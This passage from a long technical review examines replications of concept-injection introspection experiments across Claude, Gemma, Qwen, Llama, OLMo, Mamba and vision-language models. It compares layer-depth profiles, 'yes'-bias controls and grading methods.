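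They then shortened the third-person prompt. Qwen now had to detect thoughts in a second speaker called Chat, and it claimed to detect them far more often than with the long transcript. Its rate was still often significantly lower than when it reported on itself. This supports some direct access, but the result depends on an unfamiliar speaker role and on small changes in wording.

Lederman and Mahowald also ran a control that kept the usual introduction but asked Qwen whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always said no without an injection. With one, it said yes in 12% to 16% of answers at L30 and less often at later layers, compared with detection rates of 30% to 60% when asked about its own injected thoughts. Some of the detections it reported at early layers, where noticing seemed best, may therefore reflect a greater readiness to say yes, but this doesn't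 explain most of them.

A detection curve based on the models' answers may also understate noticing. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials where the models coherently denied an injection. They found that middle layers often favored "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in control trials, but this preference faded in the late layers.

### Are the labels layer numbers or percentages?

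The label L30 could mean layer 30 or 30% of depth. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers and Llama 3.1 405B has 126, so the choice matters more for Llama:

| Result | Label | Depth if it is a layer number | Depth if it is a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, largest first-person advantage | L25–L35 | 27–37% | 25–35% |
| Qwen, best naming | L70 | 74% | 70% |
| Llama, largest first-person advantage | L40–L50 | 32–40% | 40–50% |
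| Llama, best naming | L30 | 24% | 30% |

The labels are more naturally read as layer numbers than as percentages, though the evidence is mixed. Lederman and Mahowald describe the grid as a list of injection layers. They also give a range of 25% to 35% for both models, and Llama's best layers come close to that range only if the labels are layer numbers. Qwen's labels match the range exactly, which suggests percentages, but if they are layer numbers, the range is a loose conversion.

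Under either reading of the labels, Qwen's first-person advantage peaks at about a third of depth or slightly earlier, and its naming peaks at 70% or slightly later. If the labels are layer numbers, however, the last layer tested in Llama, 90, is at only 71% of depth, so the sweep could have missed a late rise in naming. Llama's early naming peak would then be weaker evidence against the pattern in Qwen.

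### Why so many apples?

When Qwen noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was usually "apple", which accounted for 3,542 of 4,733 specific wrong guesses (74.8%). "Dog" came second with 6%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The word's overall frequency cannot explain why it was guessed so often, because it makes up only about 0.003% of the words in film and television subtitles.

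Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning the models can detect something unusual without identifying it, and then guess a default. Qwen's guesses fit this well, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when prompted only to "Name a word". Llama gives "apple" 0.01% for the same prompt, so a general preference for the word does not explain why Llama also guesses it. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

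Qwen's wrong guesses of "apple" were most common where its first-person advantage was largest. At L20 to L35 and strengths 5 and 6, they often made up more than 85% of its wrong guesses. Qwen thus noticed early injections most readily where it seemed least able to name them.

The argument from wrong guesses is weaker. Lederman and Mahowald expected a model with partial access to the content to make wrong guesses related to the injected concept, and they found no such relation. But they instructed their judge, Claude 3 Haiku, to be very lenient and to count related words as correct, such as "food" for "hamburger". This removed many near misses from the wrong guesses they analyzed. The low rate of correct naming is better evidence, because it stayed low even with lenient grading.

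Lederman and Mahowald repeated the early injections in Qwen four more times and counted the words before each guess. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words at every layer tested. Correct names appeared after about 15 words with injection at L20 and about 43 at L35. If the model had already identified the concept when it detected the injection, the longer delay would have no obvious explanation. The model may instead start describing the thought while the vector makes words related to the concept more likely, until the correct name becomes likely too. Any hints it writes along the way also become input, and a name that relied on them would fail Lindsey's internality criterion.

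Correct naming was also unreliable. Qwen named the right concept on every repetition in only nine of the 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength tested.

### What happens when the injection stops before the answer

When injection continues through the answer, the model may be reporting a concept it registered earlier, or the vector may be pushing the word directly into the output. Lederman and Mahowald's prompt-only experiment, which swept Qwen's layers at strength 6, helps separate these two explanations.

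Detection barely changed at any layer, but naming fell most for injections in the middle and late layers, where it had been highest. This suggests that much of the rise in naming at late layers comes from adding the vector again at every word of the answer. At L70, the vector enters when most of the network's work on the current word is done, so few layers remain that could change "bread" to another word. The high naming rate there shows that the vector can steer the output, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model can look up an earlier thought.

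But the drop doesn't prove that the concept was missing from Qwen's cache, its internal record of the prompt, because Qwen might have failed to retrieve it. If L70 is layer 70, a vector added there leaves a trace only in the remaining two dozen or so layers, so the model can retrieve the concept from few places. Claude Opus 4.1 could still name a concept injected into a single earlier sentence, and did so best when the injection was about two thirds of the way through its layers, but in that test the prompt was a direct request for a word and didn't require the model to notice anything first.

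The stable detection rate is easier to interpret. Whatever leads Qwen to say "yes" is already available when the prompt ends, and further injection adds little. Gemma can also detect a vector that wasn't injected during the question. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected only into the four tokens that open the model's reply and the words it then wrote, Gemma still claimed detection on 44.7% of trials at layer 37.

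Their results for naming fit less well with a content-agnostic mechanism. As a baseline, they kept the same injection but asked Gemma for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. Gemma gave the exact injected word on 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when they asked about injected thoughts. If naming were only a side effect of steering, the baseline prompt should have worked about as well. The nearly tenfold difference is hard to attribute to steering alone, although the wording of the prompts may contribute to it. Asking for "the first single word" may invite a stock answer, as "Name a word" does in Qwen, while a question about thoughts may leave more room for the vector to affect the answer.

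Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller Qwen model, behaved much more like Lederman and Mahowald's large one. It reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random vectors, but it named the exact concept on only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% when asked for the first word that came to mind.

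## Could the depth profile be a general shift towards "yes"?

When no concept has been injected, a model almost always answers "no" when asked whether it detects an injected thought. Anything that makes that "no" less likely will produce some "yes" answers, and adding a large vector to the model's activations could make many of its answers less certain. If injection disrupts the model more at some layers than at others, the detection rate will peak at those layers even if the model does not detect the injection, and the depth profile would then show how much injection disrupts the model at each layer.

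To test for a general shift towards "yes", researchers inject the same vector while asking an unrelated question whose answer is also "no". In Llama 3.1 8B, this shift accounts for the whole effect. In larger models, it probably accounts for only part of it.

### How a large shift can leave the answers unchanged

The model's preference between the two answers is the difference between their logits:

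*d* = logit("yes") − logit("no")

If only these two answers are possible, the probability of "yes" is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*)). This curve is nearly flat when *d* is far below zero and steep around zero. The same shift can therefore reverse one answer and have no visible effect on another. In this invented example, injection shifts a detection question and a factual question by exactly the same amount at each depth:

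| Relative depth of injection | Shift in *d* on both questions | "Yes" to the detection question (*d* starts at −5) | "Yes" to the factual question (*d* starts at −12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no injection | 0 | 0.7% | 0.0006% |
| 30% | +2 | 5% | 0.005% |
| 60% | +6 | 73% | 0.2% |
| 90% | +3 | 12% | 0.01% |

"Yes" answers to the detection question peak sharply at 60% of depth, while 50 trials of the factual question would most likely produce none at any layer. Someone who counted answers would conclude that injection affects only the detection question.

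In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet (2025) found this pattern in a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model. Godet injected a vector for text in capital letters and asked the model either whether it detected an injected thought or whether it believed that 1+1=3. As the injection got stronger, *d* rose on both questions. At a strength of about 6, the model answered "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, but only because *d* crosses zero at a lower strength on the first question. When Godet fixed the strength and varied the injection layer, the results showed the same detailed pattern for both questions.

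A reader who ran similar tests on Gemma 2 27B got mixed results. For the concept "logic", the sweep had peaks that appeared only on the introspection question, but for some other concepts the two curves rose and fell together. Each plot covers a single concept, so this is only weak evidence that the larger model behaves differently.

Lindsey used 20 unrelated questions as a control, to rule out both a bias towards "yes" and a general loss of confidence. Injection produced no extra "yes" answers to these questions. The answers became incoherent at very high strengths, but not at strength 2, which he used for the depth plot. However, he only counted answers, so if Claude was very sure of "no", the count could have stayed at zero despite a large shift towards "yes".

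A question that the model is closer to answering "yes" would be a more sensitive control, and Lindsey's data include something like one. Injection raised affirmative answers to "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" from 20% to 42%, which nearly triples the odds. If the false positive rate on the standard prompt was at most 3%, tripling those odds would give a detection rate of at most about 8%, well below the observed 20%. A uniform shift of this size is therefore too small to explain Claude's detection rate. But the estimate is based on 50 answers to a different question, and it fails if injection shifts a confident "no" more than a hesitant one.

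### The same shift on every question in Llama 3.1 8B

Hahami and colleagues measured the shift directly. They told Llama 3.1 8B that they might inject a thought into a sentence, added a concept vector to that sentence's tokens, and asked the model to answer YES or NO on whether it had detected an injected thought. They read the logits for YES and NO at the first position of the answer, without sampling. They tested eight layers and five strengths, with ten concepts and ten sentences for each combination of layer and strength, for a total of 4,000 runs.

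Without injection, *d* was −3.96. They counted a trial as a detection if *d* rose at all above this baseline. By that measure, accuracy reached 97.3% (chance is 50%) for injection at layer 0 with strength 5. They then injected the same vectors while asking factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

| Injection layer | Apparent accuracy at strength 5 | Mean shift, detection question | Mean shift, factual questions |
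|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | 70.1% | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | 59.0% | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 12 | 53.2% | −0.33 | −0.32 |
| 16 | 51.3% | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 20 | 49.7% | −0.41 | −0.40 |
| 24 | 49.5% | −0.42 | −0.41 |
| 30 | 49.8% | −0.41 | −0.39 |

The shifts in the table are averages over the five strengths. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the detection and factual shifts correlated at *r* = 0.999. They were also similar in size, with the detection shift minus the factual shift averaging −0.01. At layer 0 and strength 5, the shifts were +3.19 and +3.22.

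Llama still leaned towards "no", though less firmly, so the 97.3% also doesn't mean that it usually said "yes". A shift of +3.19 from −3.96 leaves *d* at −0.77, where "yes" has a probability of about 32%.

So a general shift towards "yes" can produce a depth profile that looks like detection. But this profile peaks at the first layer, while Claude's peaks at two thirds of the model's depth. The unit vectors may explain part of the difference, since they favor early layers. Hahami and colleagues leave open whether larger models do better or just need stricter controls. The same Llama model can also identify which of several sentences received an injection, and a bias towards "yes" doesn't help with that task.

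### Three tests on fourteen models

The author of *Introspection or entropy?* extended the comparison to 14 open models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven depths and five strengths.

**Detection against factual questions.** The models had to answer YES or NO to a question about an injected thought or to one such as "Is the Earth flat?". The author defined an introspection score:

score = (shift in *d* on the detection question) − (shift in *d* on the factual questions)

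If injection affects all questions alike, the score is zero. The average over the models was +0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163. This average is a poor guide to any one model, because individual scores were far from zero in both directions. Qwen 1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama 3B +3.27, while OLMo 7B scored −2.79 and Qwen 32B −2.83.

The size of the shift on a question depended mostly on how the model leaned before injection. The more strongly it favored "no", the further injection moved it towards "yes". Injection seemed to shrink *d* towards zero, making the model less certain, rather than add a fixed amount to it.

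If injection shifts the model towards "yes" in general, the introspection score has a flaw, because it subtracts shifts with different starting points. For Qwen 32B, the reported *d* started at −2.4 on the detection question and rose by 0.72, while on the factual questions it started at −8.9 and rose by 3.55. The resulting score of −2.83 makes the detection question look much less affected, but injection removed about 30% of the initial preference for "no" on the detection question and 40% on the factual questions. The high positive scores could be misleading for the same reason. A fairer test would use factual questions with about the same initial *d* as the detection question.

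The two shifts also tended to rise and fall at the same depths, although in a few models, including Qwen 235B, they were only weakly correlated across individual injections. In one 8B model, the author found a correlation of 0.40 for injection at 14% of depth and 0.996 at 97%, which means the two shifts shared about 16% and 99% of their variation. The high late correlation is expected, because a vector added just before the output changes the logits almost directly, and hardly any computation remains that could treat the two questions differently. A "yes" after such a late injection is therefore almost no evidence of detection. The low early correlation is consistent with real detection, but it could also arise if injection disturbs different questions in different ways.

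With the factual shift subtracted, the score was highest at 28% of depth in the 8B model but at 55% in a 14B model. Its average over all layers and strengths was negative in both models.

One test asked about a specific concept, as in "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" The author injected either the vector for oceans or one for a very different concept, such as masquerades. A model that could read the injected content should shift more towards "yes" when the injected concept matched the one in the question. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference.

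This is good evidence against detection of specific content in these models, at least with this prompt. But it doesn't distinguish a general shift from the content-agnostic detection that Lederman and Mahowald propose, since a model that detects an anomaly without identifying it would also respond similarly to both vectors.

The author then reversed the questions, asking "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" and "Is the Earth round?". A bias towards "yes" should strengthen the "yes" to the Earth question, whereas compression should weaken it. If the model detects the injection, its answer to the control-trial question should shift towards "no".

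The results differed between models. Injection pushed the factual answers of Qwen 8B and Gemma 27B strongly towards "no", as compression predicts. Qwen 235B's answers to both questions moved towards "no", so its apparently correct response to the control-trial question may not reflect detection. Gemma 1B's answers to both moved towards "yes". Qwen 14B became much more likely to say that an injected trial was a control. Across all questions, large initial preferences in either direction shrank towards zero, which supports compression as a general tendency. Compression doesn't explain the exceptions, and the author suspects that the wording about control trials confused some models.

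### Does it matter that the injection continued during the answer?

Theia Pearson-Vogel, who co-wrote *Latent Introspection*, replied that the post's experiment differed from hers. The post's code kept adding the vector at every position after the injection began, including the one where the model chose between YES and NO. In her view, this adds noise to the scores that the post measured. It also lets the vector push the concept's name into the answer, a problem the post calls *concept leakage*. Her group injects only into an earlier part of the conversation. In that design, accurate information about introspection in the prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.2%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

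Her point about naming is convincing, but her point about noise is less so, because Hahami and colleagues also confined the injection to an earlier sentence and still found the same shift on every question. Stopping the injection early may reduce the general shift, but it won't necessarily eliminate it.

### Why a general shift is not enough in larger models

A disturbance that only compresses *d* towards zero should produce "yes" at most about half the time, averaged over many concepts, because the two answers are equally likely at *d* = 0. Claude's 20% and Gemma's 38% are both below that limit, so these rates alone don't rule out compression. Lederman and Mahowald found an average detection rate of 53.9% in Qwen3-235B at their best layer, L30, which is too close to the limit to show whether compression is enough to explain it.

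Their controls are more informative. They asked both of their large models simple questions with obvious negative answers and found little general bias towards "yes". They also applied the logit lens to these questions, which avoids the problem of counting answers. Injection made the middle layers lean towards "yes" on the detection question, but on the unrelated questions it substantially lowered the probability of "yes" relative to "no". A general bias towards "yes" would have raised it, and so would compression.

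Qwen said "yes" more often to questions closer to the introspection prompt. At L30 and strength 6, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, nearly twice as often as it said "yes" to the question about Donald Trump and the cow. The detection rate at the layers with the largest first-person advantage was higher than either. But at many other layers, Qwen reported injections in another model as often as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald think that injection at those layers makes the model say "yes" to this type of prompt in particular. A control question about the shape of the Earth would not reveal such a bias, and a sweep scored only on detection would count the resulting "yes" answers as successes.

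Claude's failure to detect most random vectors is also evidence against a general shift towards "yes", but it isn't conclusive, because a network may be less sensitive to random directions than to those it normally uses.

Macar and colleagues tested a more specific version of the objection in Gemma 3 27B: the concepts the model seems to detect might be those whose vectors happen to point in a direction that promotes "yes". They divided their 500 concepts into 242 with a detection rate of at least 32% and 258 with a lower rate, and took the difference between the two groups' average vectors. They then swapped each vector's component along this difference with that of a concept from the other group. In a separate test, they kept that component and swapped the rest of the vector.

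| Vectors | Unchanged | Part along the direction swapped | Everything else swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Both swaps had effects of similar size, so the direction can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the first swap would have exchanged the two detection rates and the second would have changed nothing. The direction does seem to carry something like assertiveness, since steering Gemma along it made its answers more enthusiastic and less cautious, and that may help some concepts produce a "yes".

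Macar and colleagues also injected the difference between two concepts' vectors in both directions, A − B and B − A. If a single direction promoted "yes", at most one of the two injections could push the model towards that answer. Among pairs of often-detected concepts, Gemma detected both injections in 23.3% of cases, compared with 3.2% among pairs of rarely detected ones. This counts against a single "yes" direction but not against compression, because a disturbance in either direction could make the model less certain.

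In their last test, they used transcoders, which break an MLP's computation down into many separate features, to find the 200 features that most directly promote "yes" and the 200 that most directly promote "no". Resetting the "yes" features to their values without injection barely changed the detection rate, while resetting the "no" features cut it from 39.5% to 10.1%. Injection thus leads to detection largely by suppressing features that support a default "no".

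That does not fit well with a simple bias towards "yes", but it is close to the original objection that injection weakens a confident "no". The most important of these features also responds to emphatic refusals in ordinary text, such as "oh no" and "say no". If injection suppressed it equally when the model was asked whether the Earth is flat, the mechanism would be general. The case for detection would be much stronger if this happened only when the model was asked about its own state. All three tests used vectors injected at layer 37, Gemma's best layer, so they do not test the shape of its depth profile.

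### Causal bypassing

*Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes a wider problem, of which a general shift is one example. To show that a report depends on an internal state, researchers change the state and check whether the report changes. But their intervention may affect the report without going through that state. Suppose researchers train a model to take risks, and it then describes itself as a risk-taker. The training may have taught it the behavior and the description separately, so that the description doesn't depend on the behavior.

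Naming an injected concept is very open to this problem, but Morris and Plunkett originally thought that detecting an injection avoided it. A vector for bread is unrelated to the idea of being injected, so they thought it could lead a model to claim an injection only through the altered state.

A commenter persuaded them to qualify this. A playwright who will win $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play might write a scene in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The patient says "yes" and describes an aardvark, but only because the playwright wants to win the money. In the same way, a model inclined to talk about oceans might say "yes" only as a way to start talking about them.

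Lindsey ran his "concept of your choice" prompt in response, and Claude succeeded almost as often as before. In the discussion, one participant suggested a harder test, in which the model is told that the injected thoughts are about some other concept. If the model had been saying "yes" only because that let it mention oceans, it would now have a reason to say "no". *Introspection or entropy?* reports a similar mismatch test, in which models said "yes" to the wrong concept as readily as to the right one. That doesn't look like an attempt to mention the injected concept, but the models could answer only YES or NO, so they couldn't have mentioned it anyway.

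### Can a model tell an injection from a strange prompt?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a different criticism. They accept that some models respond to the injection, but argue that these models may be reacting to any irregularity rather than specifically to a change in their internal states. To test this, they added a "gaslight" condition with no injection, in which the prompt itself pushed a concept with lines such as "You are obsessed with X."

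In the two-way version, the model could report only an injected thought or nothing. Much like Claude, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B rarely reported a thought on control trials and did so fairly often on injected ones. They also reported one on gaslight trials. Qwen 2.5 72B almost never reported a thought. The two-way result is weak evidence by itself, because neither option was correct on gaslight trials, and reporting an injected thought was arguably closer to the truth than reporting nothing.

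The three-way version added prompt manipulation as a possible answer. Llama 70B performed near chance and chose injection too often, while Gemma mostly chose "control". Qwen reported either kind of intervention on at most 7.7% of the relevant trials and didn't distinguish injection from prompt manipulation. With a reworded prompt, Llama split its answers on injected trials about equally between injection and manipulation.

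This failure is harder to dismiss, but it may not be purely a failure of introspection. On gaslight trials, a model could identify the manipulation by reading the prompt, so a model that misses it may be struggling with the task's format. Singh and colleagues report that the models were sensitive to the wording and the order of the options, and Gemma reproduced Lindsey's basic result with only one of their two prompts.

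They also argue that no behavioral test could prove introspection in the strong sense, by which they mean a second process that monitors the first. A model also reads its own hidden states when it labels a review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. On their view, the circuit that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma is a step towards the right kind of evidence, but it could still be ordinary anomaly detection. Even so, a depth profile of anomaly detection would differ from one of disruption, because it would show at what depth an injection has to occur for the model to detect that something is out of place. That is close to what Lindsey himself infers from a "yes".

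The critique also provides little evidence about the band around two thirds of depth, because Singh and colleagues tested mostly very early injections. They chose the layer and strength at which each model was most often correct. For Llama 70B, that was layer 2 of 80 in both versions of the test. For Gemma, it was layer 8 of 62 in the two-way version and layer 2 in the three-way version. Macar and colleagues had found the best results for Gemma at layer 37, but Singh and colleagues did not include that layer in their grid.

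Two experimental choices may have favored early layers. The experiments used unit vectors with fixed strengths for every model except Gemma. They also recorded each vector at the concept word, where even the first layers carry the word's identity, whereas Lindsey recorded vectors at the end of the prompt. No one has yet run the three-way test with vectors like Lindsey's at the depths where Claude and Gemma did best.

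## Does the same band appear across model families and sizes?

Only part of the Claude result carries over to other models. Several models detect injected concepts far more often than they raise false alarms, and their success depends strongly on the injection layer. The best layer is less consistent across models. Four models have been tested across layers on Lindsey's combined measure, which requires a model to both detect an injected concept and name it. Three of them peak between 60% and 74% of depth, but Llama 3.1 405B peaks at 30% or earlier. If only detection counts, the peak in Qwen3 235B also moves earlier, to about a third of depth.

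### Layers found by a sweep and layers merely used

In the table below, "best" marks a layer that scored highest when researchers compared several, and "used" marks a layer from an experiment that did not compare depths. Lederman and Mahowald's L labels could be layer numbers or percentages, so the table gives two percentages for each.

| Experiment | Parameters | Layers | Layers tested | Layer (relative depth) | Detection rate | Introspection rate | False positives |
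|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, Lindsey | undisclosed | undisclosed | spread over the full depth | best: about two thirds | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues | 27 billion | 62 | a range of depths | best: 37 (60%) | 38% | about 18–25% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with a gray picture, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 27 billion | 62 | seven, from 21 to 41 | best: 37 (60%) | 45% | 31% | 3 of 972 |
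| Qwen3 235B, Lederman and Mahowald | 235 billion | 94 | 15, from L20 to L90 | best: L30 (30–32%) for noticing, L70 (70–74%) for naming | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Lederman and Mahowald | 405 billion | 126 | eight, from L20 to L90 | best: L30 (24–30%) for both | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, independent replication | 405 billion | 126 | 70, 84, 90, 100 | none | – | 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 |
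| Qwen3 235B, Macar and colleagues | 235 billion | 94 | 75 | used: 75 (80%) | higher than Gemma's | – | 0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, Macar and colleagues | 32 billion | 64 | 19, 22, 25 | used: 25 (39%) | about 10% | 3.5% | about 0% |

The rates are only roughly comparable. Macar and colleagues graded Gemma's answers by nearly the same rules Lindsey used, while Lederman and Mahowald counted only coherent answers and accepted related words as correct names. Stricter grading would lower their rates of 14% and 13%.

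Macar and colleagues' use of two layers, at 39% and 80% of depth, isn't evidence of a peak at either depth. The second, layer 75 of Qwen3 235B, is close to layer 70, where Lederman and Mahowald found the best naming. But their detection rate at layer 75 was 22.7%, less than half the rate at layer 30, so a much earlier layer would probably be better for studying detection in this model.

Another experiment by Macar and colleagues suggests that detection in OLMo may peak at a later layer than the one they used. They tested five models at 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of depth, before and after removing the direction in activation space that makes a model refuse harmful requests. They estimated detection from the logits for "yes" and "no" instead of from written answers. In both Gemma and OLMo, removing the direction widened the gap between detection and false positives most at 60% of depth, which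 is layer 38 in OLMo. The gap grew by 58 percentage points in Gemma and 15 in OLMo. This is only a hint about where OLMo would peak, because the layer with the largest gain may not have the highest detection rate.

### Why did one replication on Llama 3.1 405B find nothing?

An independent researcher repeated Lindsey's test on Llama 3.1 405B and got no successes in 400 injected trials. In the main run, the researcher injected at layer 84 of 126, two thirds of the way through. This run used only two vectors, one for "love" and one for text in capital letters, with 20 trials for each combination of vector, strength and prompt. There were also no false positives in 80 control trials. Further runs at layers 70, 90 and 100, and with finer steps in strength, produced no successes either.

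Llama never met all of Lindsey's requirements for a successful answer at once. When the capital-letters vector was injected at a strength below about 11, Llama's answers were coherent but didn't mention the concept. Above that, it named the concept, but in gibberish such as long runs of the word "caps". For "love", this change happened at a lower strength.

This replication tested only layers from 56% to 79% of depth, so it could easily have missed an earlier peak. Lederman and Mahowald found one in the same model. Their detection rate fell from 31.7% at L30 to 4.3% at L70, and correct naming fell from 12.9% at L30 to 0.7% at L80. Whether the labels are layer numbers or percentages, L30 is well before the range that gave the null result, while L70 and L80 are within it or just past its end. The two experiments therefore agree that Llama does badly with late injections.

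The choice of strengths also made a success less likely. Lederman and Mahowald based their main Llama results on strengths 7 to 10 and found that coherence collapsed almost completely at 11. The null result's main run used strengths 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18. The units may differ, but Llama's answers broke down at around 11 in both experiments. If the units match, only strength 10 fell within the 7 to 10 range, and it had 80 trials. That many trials would produce no successes 57% of the time if the true success rate were 0.7%, and about ten successes at the L30 rate of 12.9%.

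Two concepts are also a small sample. Gemma never detected some concepts, so even many trials with two vectors are weak evidence about other concepts. The researcher ran Llama with its weights rounded to 8 bits to save memory, and acknowledged that this might have disturbed its activations.

The researcher tentatively concluded that introspective awareness, as Lindsey measures it, comes from Anthropic's particular training of its largest models. Gemma is strong evidence against this, because Google trained it and it has only 27 billion parameters, yet it does about as well as Claude Opus 4.1 under similar grading. The null result supports the narrower conclusion that the depth at which Claude did best is a poor place to inject a concept into Llama.

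### Fourteen models on the same grid

*Introspection or entropy?* is the broadest replication, covering 14 models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, ranging in size from Gemma 1B to Qwen 235B. The author injected 50 concepts into every model at five strengths from 3.5 to 6.0 and at seven depths (about 14%, 28%, 43%, 57%, 71%, 86% and 100%). Using the same relative depths makes the models easier to compare, but the grid is too coarse to distinguish the best depths of Claude and Gemma, which both fall between 57% and 71%.

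The author reported the best depth for three Qwen models, based on the introspection score, which subtracts the shift on factual questions.

| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | Average score over all layers and strengths | Concepts with a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B | 10 of 36 | 28% | −0.52 | 18 of 50 |
| Qwen 14B | 22 of 40 | 55% | −0.35 | 19 of 50 |
| Qwen 32B | 9 of 64 | 14% | −2.83 | 0 of 50 |

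These peaks clearly fall at different relative depths, whereas the author argues that they should line up if models had an "introspection zone" at a fixed relative depth. All three models belong to one family, which removes some of the training differences that complicate comparisons between companies.

But the peaks are weak. The average scores are negative, and in Qwen 32B even the best layer was only slightly positive. The score also puts that model at a disadvantage because its two kinds of question had such unequal starting points. Because the score doesn't measure whether a model can name the concept, an early peak in it doesn't contradict the peak Lindsey found two thirds of the way through the model. Qwen3 235B shows how both can occur in one model.

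The injection strengths may also have been too high. In all three models, the score fell steadily as strength increased, for example from −0.29 at strength 3.5 to −0.84 at 6.0 in Qwen 8B. The best strength may therefore be below the lowest one tested, and the best layer might be different at that strength.

### Six vision-language models

At first sight, the sweeps by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues are the best evidence for a common band. They tried seven depths and five relative strengths in each of six models that accept images, and the best layer was always between 50% and 66% of depth. Besides Gemma, the models were:

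| Model | Best layer (relative depth) | Detection, concept vectors | Detection, random vectors | Correct name when asked about thoughts | Correct name when asked for any word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20 (50%) | 28.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19 (59%) | 2.7% | 0% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18 (50%) | 61.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 20 (56%) | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
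| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21 (66%) | 30.0% | 21.3% | 5.3% | – |

The researchers chose each model's best layer by how often the model both detected and named the concept, and these five models almost never did both. Four of them named the concept more often when the prompt just asked for the first word that came to mind. LLaVA didn't follow that prompt, so it can't be compared this way, but its detection rate for random vectors was not far below its rate for concept vectors. For these models, the best layer is very weak evidence of where reports of injected concepts work.

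Success rates this low also make the choice of best layer unreliable. The researchers chose it from 35 combinations of layer and strength, testing each on 50 concepts. If every combination had a true success rate of 1% and the results were independent, about 96% of sweeps would still include a combination with two or more successes, so a layer could look best by chance.

The seven layers tested in Gemma run from 21 to 41, or from 34% to 66% of depth, so the experiment could not have detected a peak at 14% or 80%. If the researchers covered a similar range in the other models, the band from 50% to 66% makes up half of the range they tested.

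Gemma's own peak is much better supported, but its exact position depends on the prompt. With the standard prompt, the success rate was 34.7% at layer 37 and 8.0% at layer 33. When the researchers asked about the injected thought before asking what was in the picture, the rate dropped to zero at layer 37 but was still 5.3% at layer 33. Layer 33 also did better with a paraphrased prompt, at 22.7% against 18.0%, but that prompt made Gemma report thoughts on most pictures of objects even without an injection. Both layers are still just past the middle of the network, with layer 33 at 53% of depth.

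An introduction adapted from Lindsey's prompt reduced detection at layer 37 to zero. Macar and colleagues used nearly the same introduction without a picture, and Gemma detected 38% of injections at that layer. Having to describe a picture seems to have changed how Gemma reported the concept, since it often named the concept as something it saw.

The useful depth also changed when the concept entered through the picture. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues built vectors from pictures of objects and added them at the gray image's token positions. Gemma then reported the object as visible on 62% of trials with injection at layer 5 and on 47% at layer 21, but almost never reported it as an injected thought. Injection had no such effect at layer 0 (before the first language-model layer), layer 29 or layer 37. In a separate experiment, replacing the picture's activations with those of a gray picture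 from layer 25 onwards no longer undid the picture's effect on reports. By that depth, the text positions had apparently already received the relevant information from the picture. A vector added to the image tokens at layer 37 would therefore come too late to affect the report, even though that layer is the best one for adding a text-based vector to the answer.

Gemma did not reproduce Claude's result on another of Lindsey's tasks. Claude often accepted a prefilled word as intended if Lindsey had injected the matching concept earlier. In a picture version of this task, Gemma accepted the word on at most 1.3% of trials with injection at layer 29 or 37 (47% and 60% of depth), which are on either side of Claude's best depth for the task. Gemma may have judged the word mainly by whether it matched the picture, so the result might be different without a picture.

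### Mamba models have no comparable sweep

Mamba models replace attention with a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that each block updates at every token. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, edited concepts in three generations of these models. In the 64-block models, their edits covered blocks 16 to 48, or 25% to 75% of depth. Editing the recurrent state alone could change the word a model reported. But the experiment tested whether edits changed the answer, which can happen without the model noticing them. Because each edit covered a whole band of blocks, the results also can't show which depth works best.

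A depth sweep of Mamba would need separate curves for the residual stream and the recurrent state, because the same relative depth would mean something slightly different for each. A vector added to the state at block 40 can affect later tokens through block 40 itself, while a vector added to that block's output can affect them only through later blocks.

### Size or training?

Size alone doesn't explain which models succeed. Gemma has 27 billion parameters but names injected concepts more reliably than Qwen3 235B or Llama 3.1 405B, even though a more lenient judge graded those two. However, Macar and colleagues found that Qwen3 235B detected injections more often than Gemma on the same prompts. A rigid answer format also suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen, which they interpret as a sign that introspection is more robust in larger models. But the two models come from different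 companies, so differences in training could explain this just as well.

The evidence that training matters is stronger, because researchers can compare versions of the same model. Macar and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 3 27B the conversation as plain text. It claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of control trials and on 39.5% to 41.7% of injected trials at strengths up to 4. At strength 4, the finished model claimed detection on 38.2% of injected trials and on no control trials. Later training hardly changed how often Gemma claimed detection on injected trials, but it eliminated the false alarms.

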